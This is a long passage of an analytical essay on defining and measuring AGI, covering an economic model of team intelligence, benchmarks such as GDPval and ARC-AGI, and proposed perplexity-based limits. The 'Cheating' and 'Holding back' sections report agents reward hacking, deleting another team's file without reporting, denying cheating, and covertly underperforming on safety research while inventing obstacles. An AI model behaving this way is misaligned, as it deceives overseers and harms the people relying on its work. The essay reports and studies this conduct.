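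They develop the idea in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), starting with an imaginary economy of 14 people. Six coders have a score of 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers have the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 for both, but they are much better than the others at helping people work together. Every firm needs both coding and writing, so the model combines a firm's average scores in a way that penalises weakness in either:

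competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder alone gets 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5, although no member could exceed 1.8 alone. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", and because of it a team can do better than an AI that beats each member individually.

Coordination determines how large a firm should be. Extra workers let a firm divide up its tasks, but they also mean more meetings and more misunderstandings. In the example, output per worker is highest when

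number of workers = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so the best size for their firm is six people. With the coordinators' score of 0.97, it would be about 57. At a score of 1 or above, there is no best size, because every additional worker makes the others more productive. No human organisation works like that, but copies of one AI model might come closer, since they can pass on all their work in progress and don't compete with each other for promotion.

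The model gives the following pay, in multiples of what it costs to run one copy of an AI:

- Six coders with nobody else to work with earn 1.49 each.
- Once the writers join them, the coders earn 4.13.
- With the coordinators as well, the coders and writers earn 4.15 and the coordinators 2.41. A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70.
- When an AI arrives that is about as good as the average person working alone, the coders and writers earn 2.90 and the coordinators 1.30.

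The coders are as good at coding in the last case as in the first, but their pay nearly triples because they get useful colleagues, then falls by 30% because machines add to the supply of what they make. The coordinators would come last in any test of individual skill, yet in a firm they earn more than coders did before the writers came. This is a serious problem for using wages to measure a person's intelligence. Hanson made the same point about production functions, but here the inputs are people.

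Imas and colleagues call the formula for output a little ad hoc and say their scenarios aren't forecasts. They chose the skill scores, so the result that coders need writers is to be expected. But the conclusion about pay doesn't depend on those numbers, because in almost any economic model a worker's pay depends on who else is available.

The predictions about AI depend much more on the assumptions. If AI becomes better than everyone at coding and writing but coordinates no better than before, its firms stay small, with about seven copies of the AI each, and human coordinators earn more than human specialists (0.48 against 0.39). If its coordination passes 1, one giant AI firm takes over the largest market, even if the AI's other skills are modest, and some of the human coordinators lose their jobs. In a version where people can earn 1 elsewhere, raising the AI's coordination past about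 0.85 cuts the number of specialists with jobs from twelve to zero all at once.

AI agents do not seem to have reached that point yet. Imas and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which teams of language models failed 41% to 87% of their tasks, often because they lost information when handing work over. Those systems are now old, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

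In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, Ethan Mollick reports that executives have told him of small teams that became ten to a hundred times more productive with AI while the companies around them didn't. The teams are also causing a good deal of infighting. If 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI, he says, the company just has 10,000 private accounts. These are anecdotes from companies that adopted AI eagerly, but they fit the idea that capability on individual tasks is no longer the only thing limiting businesses.

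In a post about the essay, Imas says the effects of AI will probably show up in wages before employment. In the 14-person economy, the arrival of the average AI cuts the coordinators' pay by almost half but everyone keeps working, so a government that counted only lost jobs would miss the effect.

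## How the definition shapes AI companies' goals

Companies decide what AI to build, although the 14-person economy treats it as something that simply arrives. A company that defines AGI by paid work may be more likely to build machines that do paid work. Researchers would turn the definition into a benchmark, engineers would train models on similar tasks, and the company would sell the result, with the sales attracting investment that pays for the next round. All of these steps have happened, but it is much harder to show that the definition caused them.

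### From a definition to an investment

GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, is the clearest case of a definition shaping a benchmark. Its full title ends with "economically valuable tasks", which is nearly the wording of the charter, and its designers chose occupations by the total wages paid in each. Nothing in Legg and Hutter's formula would have led them to choose occupations that way.

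Reinforcement learning connects benchmarks to training. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies need practice workplaces for this, which they call environments. One might contain a copy of a shop's customer database, an instruction to refund a particular order, and a program that checks whether the right refund went through. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A month later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for training. These reports are good evidence that AI companies train models on office work, but they don't show that a definition led the companies to do it, since a bank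 would pay for a model that builds spreadsheets whether or not anyone called it AGI.

Products now look a lot like the benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented the company's new model as able to fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. OpenAI also reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, repeats the company's claim that Astra cut a job search from five hours to under three minutes. (Presumably it found some vacancies, not a job.)

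Much of the evidence for the last link, from products to investment, is company rhetoric. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), describes a loop in which better models open up new work, and revenue from that work pays for better models. She writes that for customers "the result that matters is the completed task", and adds that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But that figure counts effort, so an agent that works all day without making progress raises it as much as one that finishes something. Bensinger provides some outside support, reporting that investors' confidence in AI depends heavily on the promise of agents that work around the clock.

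### What the companies say they want

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. There is little support for his belief under the charter's definition, which requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Astra later scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, far short of "most" even for freelance work done on computers.

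OpenAI's leaders have also rejected the most literal reading of the charter. In a 2026 statement of the company's aims, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", a line TechRadar used as the title of its article.

In a public letter in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. He said others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on a dole. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. Meta sells advertising on social networks, so it would benefit from that change.

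At least one firm accepts Zuckerberg's description of his rivals. Mechanize, a startup founded in 2025, says its goal is to fully automate the economy, and it builds training environments that imitate jobs. In its launch announcement, it estimated the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total that the world's workers earn. Huang reasoned similarly when he compared AI's market with the world economy.

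### Definitions or money?

Perhaps a company builds what customers will pay for, however it defines intelligence. OpenAI's history supports this explanation. A year after it adopted the charter, its best-known projects included a team of programs that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. GDPval came six years later. By then OpenAI had kept its definition but gained hundreds of millions of users and many business customers. Its models had also become good enough to attempt office work, so customers may not be the whole explanation.

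OpenAI didn't follow the charter where it pointed away from easy progress, either. Its definition calls for some physical work, yet OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, because, according to its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, there was too little data to train on. (It later started another.)

In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman explained why OpenAI had more recently given up video generation. He said that the company didn't have enough computing power even for its two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that it needed to learn from how people use AI in "knowledge work". He also said that text models would lead to AGI, but he didn't give that as a reason for the change.

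Companies with different definitions also sell similar products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", but his company sells agents to many of the same businesses as OpenAI. Bensinger reports that OpenAI was struggling to catch up with Anthropic among those customers when it launched Astra.

Companies do sometimes accept slower progress. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the opinion blog Tech Trenches, quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic had also postponed training its next model by more than a month to improve security. The blog objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date, and that products kept coming out on schedule. Even if the delay was real, Anthropic gave security and safety as its reasons, not a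 view about what intelligence is.

The definition's influence is hard to separate completely from that of commercial incentives, because defining intelligence by paid work leads researchers toward tasks people already pay for. Commercial incentives probably account for most of what the companies build. The definition seems to have more influence on which results they announce and on promises such as the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract.

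### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that those incentives favor automation, in which a machine replaces a worker, over augmentation, in which it helps the worker do more or do something new. He thought too much effort goes into automation, partly because researchers since Turing have aimed at machines that resemble people.

Brynjolfsson imagined that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece. Nobody would have needed to herd sheep or make pots, and output per hour of human labour would have risen sharply. But people would still have eaten from clay pots and burned incense over the sick. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things that no ancient Greek could do, such as vaccinating a child. A benchmark that tests whether a machine can match today's professionals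 at today's tasks would have given Daedalus credit for a mechanical shepherd but not for a vaccine.

The trap is that workers lose their bargaining power when machines replace them. Workers who are needed to run the machines can insist on a share of what the machines produce, because they can refuse to work. Once replaced, they depend on whoever owns the machines and have no obvious way to regain that power.

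Brynjolfsson blamed businesses and governments as well as researchers. A manager can easily put a machine into an existing job, whereas augmentation often means redesigning the whole process. The United States also gives firms a reason to prefer machines by taxing labour more heavily than capital. If two firms each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none, they may owe the same tax on profits, but only the first brings in payroll taxes and income tax on wages.

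Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in 2023 that automating one worker's skills often augments another worker. Satellite navigation automated the knowledge that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring, which let many other people drive for a living. Similarly, a carpenter's jig lets an apprentice make accurate cuts that would otherwise take more skill.

Brynjolfsson's own research, with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, fits their reply rather well. They studied about 5,000 customer-support workers who were given an AI assistant that suggested what to type, based on past conversations, including those of the best workers. On average, the workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced gained much more, and the best gained hardly anything. So a system that imitated human work augmented most of the people who used it, at least while the company kept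 people in the job.

This weakens the claim that human-like AI must replace people, but it doesn't answer the complaint about benchmarks. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI working alone. In 2025, Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed that researchers should also run "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI do the task together. A company that wanted to augment workers would at least need to measure whether its AI had done so.

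### One goal for a whole field

A broader attack came from Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They think AGI is a bad goal for researchers under any definition, and describe six traps that it makes worse:

- The illusion of consensus, in which people share a word and assume that they share a goal.
- Bad science, because no experiment can refute a claim about something nobody has defined.
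- Presumed value-neutrality, in which researchers treat an ethical or political choice as a technical one. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of their examples.
- The goal lottery, in which incentives, circumstances or luck decide which goals researchers adopt. Here they cite OpenAI's economic definition.
- Generality debt, which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
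- Normalized exclusion, in which the people a system will affect, and experts in other fields, have no say in its goals.

The goal lottery, in which a field adopts goals because of incentives or luck rather than merit, is another version of the commercial explanation. If incentives led companies to choose the paid-work definition, then the definition is as much a result of their goals as a cause. Generality debt, which builds up when developers call a system general and put off deciding what it should do, is easiest to see in a product. A company that sells a hospital a "general" assistant can leave the nurses to discover which tasks it does badly.

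Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue many specific goals instead of one vague one, and involve more people in choosing them. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is hard to disagree with, but it is at least as vague as AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. In 2023, for example, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin's group accepts that such work might avoid some of the traps, but objects that people usually want AGI as a goal because it gives the field one unifying vision, which leaves less room for others.

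Defenders of AGI can say that this is what made it useful. Around 2018, many researchers built separate systems for translating, summarising and answering questions. OpenAI, which wanted generality, kept enlarging a single model that predicted text, and that model learned to do all three. Pursuing specific goals would have looked more sensible at the time but would probably have taken longer. Long before DeepMind had anything to sell, ambition also helped it recruit and fund people who later worked on protein structures.

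But a shared goal or method saves effort only if it is a good one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to the decades in which AI researchers neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's models, while industry invested in programs made of hand-written rules. Engineers at OpenAI also had a very specific goal in their daily work, which was to improve their models' prediction of the next word.

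### Cheating

A system rewarded for finished work may find a way to get the reward without doing the work properly, no matter who picks the target. Researchers call this reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of it in December 2026, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. Judged only by the space it freed, the agent did excellent work, but it deleted a 9,100 MB file that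 another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The rates depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat in a particular office. Other testers have found the same behaviour. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

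The differences between models suggest that training for finished work doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. OpenAI has the best-known paid-work definition and the lowest cheating rate, and the rates for two of Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points. Progress can also reverse. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the released product's safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The later GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at keeping to users' limits and at explaining what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that OpenAI scrapped its release. A company that cared only about completed tasks would have released it, but profit alone could explain the decision, since customers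 don't want an agent that ignores them.

### Holding back

Cheating makes a system look more capable than it is, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could look less capable than it was. In August 2026, some of its researchers noticed that when they used the model for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched models.

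OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks to test whether the subject of the research was responsible. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the two tasks in each pair had the same technical content. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, so one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

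The gap of 6 percentage points fell only to 5 when OpenAI excluded runs in which Astra openly refused, and to 4.7 when it also excluded those in which the model's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poor work, although runs with doubts may have differed in other ways. Some of the tasks were questionable on their face, such as training a model to evade monitoring. An OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* thought the simplest explanation was that the model treated such tasks as "sketchy" but didn't want to refuse them outright. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research.

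IT之家 adds that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and that one of the graders gave hidden withholding relatively generous scores compared with an open refusal or a complete job. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the increase, but if it did, training meant to reward work taught the model to do less.

The paired tasks are a problem for anyone who measures intelligence by output. Astra had the same knowledge and faced the same technical problem both times, so the 10% can't be a simple measure of its ability. Employers know that a good accountant who disapproves of a client may do a slow, poor job. Finished work depends on willingness as well as ability, and an evaluator who sees only a bad result may not know which was missing.

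### Predicting text instead of doing work

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that the industry should limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, and raise the limits only as safeguards improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it. To measure progress towards each limit, they favoured perplexity, which isn't based on finished work, alongside other tests. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

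Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The square root of their product, 1/4, is the model's typical probability for a correct token. Its perplexity is the inverse, 4, the same as if it had picked at random among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better.

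In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes how models gained abilities as their log-perplexity fell. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of a correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that did the mathematics. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants companies to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they have better ways to monitor models.

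This measure avoids some of the problems of the paid-work definition. Nobody has to choose a list of jobs or decide what care work is worth, and a falling wage can't change the score. But the measure still depends on work, because the text is OpenAI's internal code and the model scores well by predicting what programmers produced. Pachocki also admits that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it matters because new abilities tend to follow when it falls. He lists three other weaknesses: companies use different data, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and the measure misses gains made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

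That last weakness is the most serious. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but doubts that it can serve as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers he used for OpenAI's models, together with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

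| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three predict text about equally well, but reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 far more capable. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes the same pattern over a longer period, with little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

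A company could also manipulate the figure. Because the figure would be a limit rather than a goal, the company would be tempted to make a model look worse than it is instead of better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give almost no probability to words like "zero", so its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other proposals.

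Kaplan also worries about how companies would respond. If they couldn't improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score. As Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, they could also use the wait to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of the fully trained model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. The benchmarks would again measure finished tasks, which would bring back the problem that Astra exposed. A model that quietly held back would score lower and seem further from the limit than it was. The auditors would therefore need to check the score and look for signs of withheld effort.

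## Learning and mental breadth as rival measures, since 2019

### Buying skill

A company that knows which tasks will be on a test can train its model on similar tasks until it does well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more practice data. Neither method necessarily makes the system better at unfamiliar tasks.

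Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data it would play very well, but if the rules changed, someone would have to collect the data again. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. Chollet says we can't infer this about a chess program. The engineers needed intelligence to write it, but the program has no more intelligence than the ink and paper of a written proof.

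He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. He uses three quantities to make this exact:

- Priors are the useful information about a task that the system has before it starts practising.
- Experience is the useful information it receives during practice, provided that the information is new to it. Repeating a lesson adds nothing for a system that has already learned it, but counts again for one that hasn't.
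- Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution differs from the simplest rule that fits the practice examples.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. The practice points are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true", so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also "true". A program that stored both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would have succeeded, although it is longer.

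For each task, the measure is roughly:

value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the tasks of interest and over the different ways training might go. He expresses priors, experience and difficulty as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

Suppose two systems become equally good at sorting customers' complaints, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. Anyone who looked only at the sorted complaints would rate them the same. Let the value and skill both be 1, the difficulty 0.5, and each system's priors 0.1. If the fast learner's examples gave it experience of 0.4, it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The slow learner needed to see the same things many times, so its experience might be 4.9, for a score of 0.5 / (0.1 + 4.9), or 0.1.

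But perhaps the fast learner needed only ten examples because an engineer had written most of the answer into it. Then its priors might be 0.9 and its experience 0.05. The difficulty would also fall, say to 0.05, because Chollet adjusts it for what the system knew at the start. Its score would be 0.05 / 0.95, about half the slow learner's. So a tester who counts examples also has to know what the system started with, which was the problem with Betty the crow.

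Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure. In practice, Chollet advises comparing systems with similar priors, on tasks that neither the systems nor their developers have seen.

Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's idea of a universal scale, because human intelligence is quite specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very crude method at finding the longest one. He would judge human-like intelligence by tasks that matter to people. Someone still has to choose those tasks, but that choice is easier to debate than the choice of a reference machine.

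### Coloured grids

Chollet published his definition with a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One task is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another is to find the shape that appears most often. The tasks rely only on ideas that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, and use no words or arrows.

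In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until they began to reason at length before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 before. The Decoder reported that o3 scored 4%, against a human average of 60%. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reported that by December 2025 the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A more elaborate system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 per task. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, and several companies' models at 98.5% on the original test.

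ARC Prize suspects that some of this improvement came from training on puzzles like ARC's, whether or not developers intended this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this process covers so many possible puzzles that the model has little left to work out during the test. Models receive the grids as numbers, and Gemini 3 correctly matched those numbers to ARC's colours without being told the code. This is good evidence that its training included ARC material, but it does not show how much that material raised its score.

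Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives another reason to be careful with these scores. A model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A year earlier, that would have been close to the score of the best commercial model, which could also write programs and discuss history.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

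ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of moves a typical successful person took by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. If the person took 10 moves, an AI that took 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves affect the score, so a model can reason for an hour before pressing a key without lowering it.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and a game could qualify if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that an average person can solve them all. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

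No leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. Chollet said rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% later that month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the harness ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory-management features. OpenAI included the 99.9% score in its launch announcement for Astra.

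With OpenAI's features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games.

Astra was still far less cost-efficient than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid the testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses. Chollet's paper allows for other kinds of efficiency, including time, energy and computing, and using those could change how Astra and the testers rank.

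### One model, two scores

The shared harness lets a model keep any notes it writes, but discards its private reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move. The model also could no longer see its oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead of cutting them off, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

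Astra's two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the "high" setting it scored 54.8% with the shared harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. At the maximum setting it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. The harness therefore accounts for about 36 to 45 percentage points.

A person who played under the shared harness would be rather like Otto, who has to rely on his notebook. The human testers kept their memories between moves, so the score with OpenAI's features is better for comparing Astra with people. The shared harness has the advantage of giving every company's model the same conditions, but this can favour models whose training happened to suit those conditions. Combining the figures from Faisal and ARC Prize shows that the choice changes the ranking:

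| Model | Shared harness | Company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A model can't play without some harness, so no score measures the model alone. But Chollet's idea of priors helps to decide how much credit the model deserves. If a harness contains information about how to solve the task, its designers have done some of the work. A team at Duke University built a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize took this as evidence that the designers' strategies suited some games and not others. OpenAI's two settings only help a model remember its own thinking, and the company uses them in its ordinary products, so it is reasonable to give Astra most of the credit for the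 99.9%. Outsiders can't tell, though, how much Astra was trained on similar games.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to navigate, then others to handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. This satisfies even the demanding part of Bergson's definition, the ability to keep varying one's tools. ARC Prize attributes results from this harness to the model and its tools together, because the human testers didn't have even a scratch pad.

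ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It called Astra a major milestone but did not claim it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. It had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard. But if AGI requires the ability to learn *any* human skill, a single test can show only that a system falls short. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

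### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Some researchers agree with Chollet about learning but think the word "general" should be dropped. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. Chollet's definition is about learning, while OpenAI's charter is about doing important human tasks.

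Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, say that a useful definition must meet three criteria. The goal must be possible in theory. The definition must be consistent, so anything it calls general must really be general. And there must be a way to measure progress.

They reject the charter's definition because it can't be assessed, since a tester would need a set of benchmarks that never stopped growing. Their table of failed definitions lists the same wording again under a different source, where they object that it isn't general because it covers only economically valuable tasks. The two objections are compatible, but the second concerns only the name "AGI", and OpenAI could answer it by choosing another name. The first is more serious, although a tester could estimate the share of work a system can do from a good sample of tasks, as a pollster does with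 voters.

Critics of Legg and Hutter's definition argue that it fails because nothing with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. This is a fair objection to universal intelligence as a goal, but not as a measure, because a measure can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of its scale.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI system could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure such a system by how fast it acquires new skills.

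Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers beat him easily, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that people who argue this confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer), it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

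This dispute is largely about whether to include those limits. With enough paper and time, a person could beat Carlsen by following a chess program's instructions by hand, but a single game would probably take longer than a lifetime. Hassabis and Musk describe what a brain could do without such limits, which doesn't tell us much about how to compare people with machines that have their own limits.

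SAI also has trouble meeting its creators' own criteria. It covers every task humans can do, an even longer list than the charter's. Learning speed can be measured on any one task, but someone still has to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues say tasks outside the human range must have "utility", but leave others to decide what that means.

They expect specialised systems to win, because a system that has to handle both protein folding and laundry will probably be worse at each than a specialist. They cite the "no free lunch" results, but these concern performance averaged over all possible problems, and the problems people care about have much in common. Astra, which scored 99.9% on the games, also scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 91.5% on a test of finding information online. A specialist might do better at any one of these, but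 breadth has evidently not prevented very high scores.

### Profiles of ability

Other researchers define general intelligence by a range of mental abilities, not by learning alone. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues said an AGI should match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their test on a psychological theory of human abilities and gave equal weight to ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

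GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. These figures are now out of date, but the breakdown shows why a profile can be useful. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. It could do a difficult calculation for a customer and not remember her the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that developers can hide this weakness by giving a model a very long record to read. This is much the same problem as deciding what to credit to a harness.

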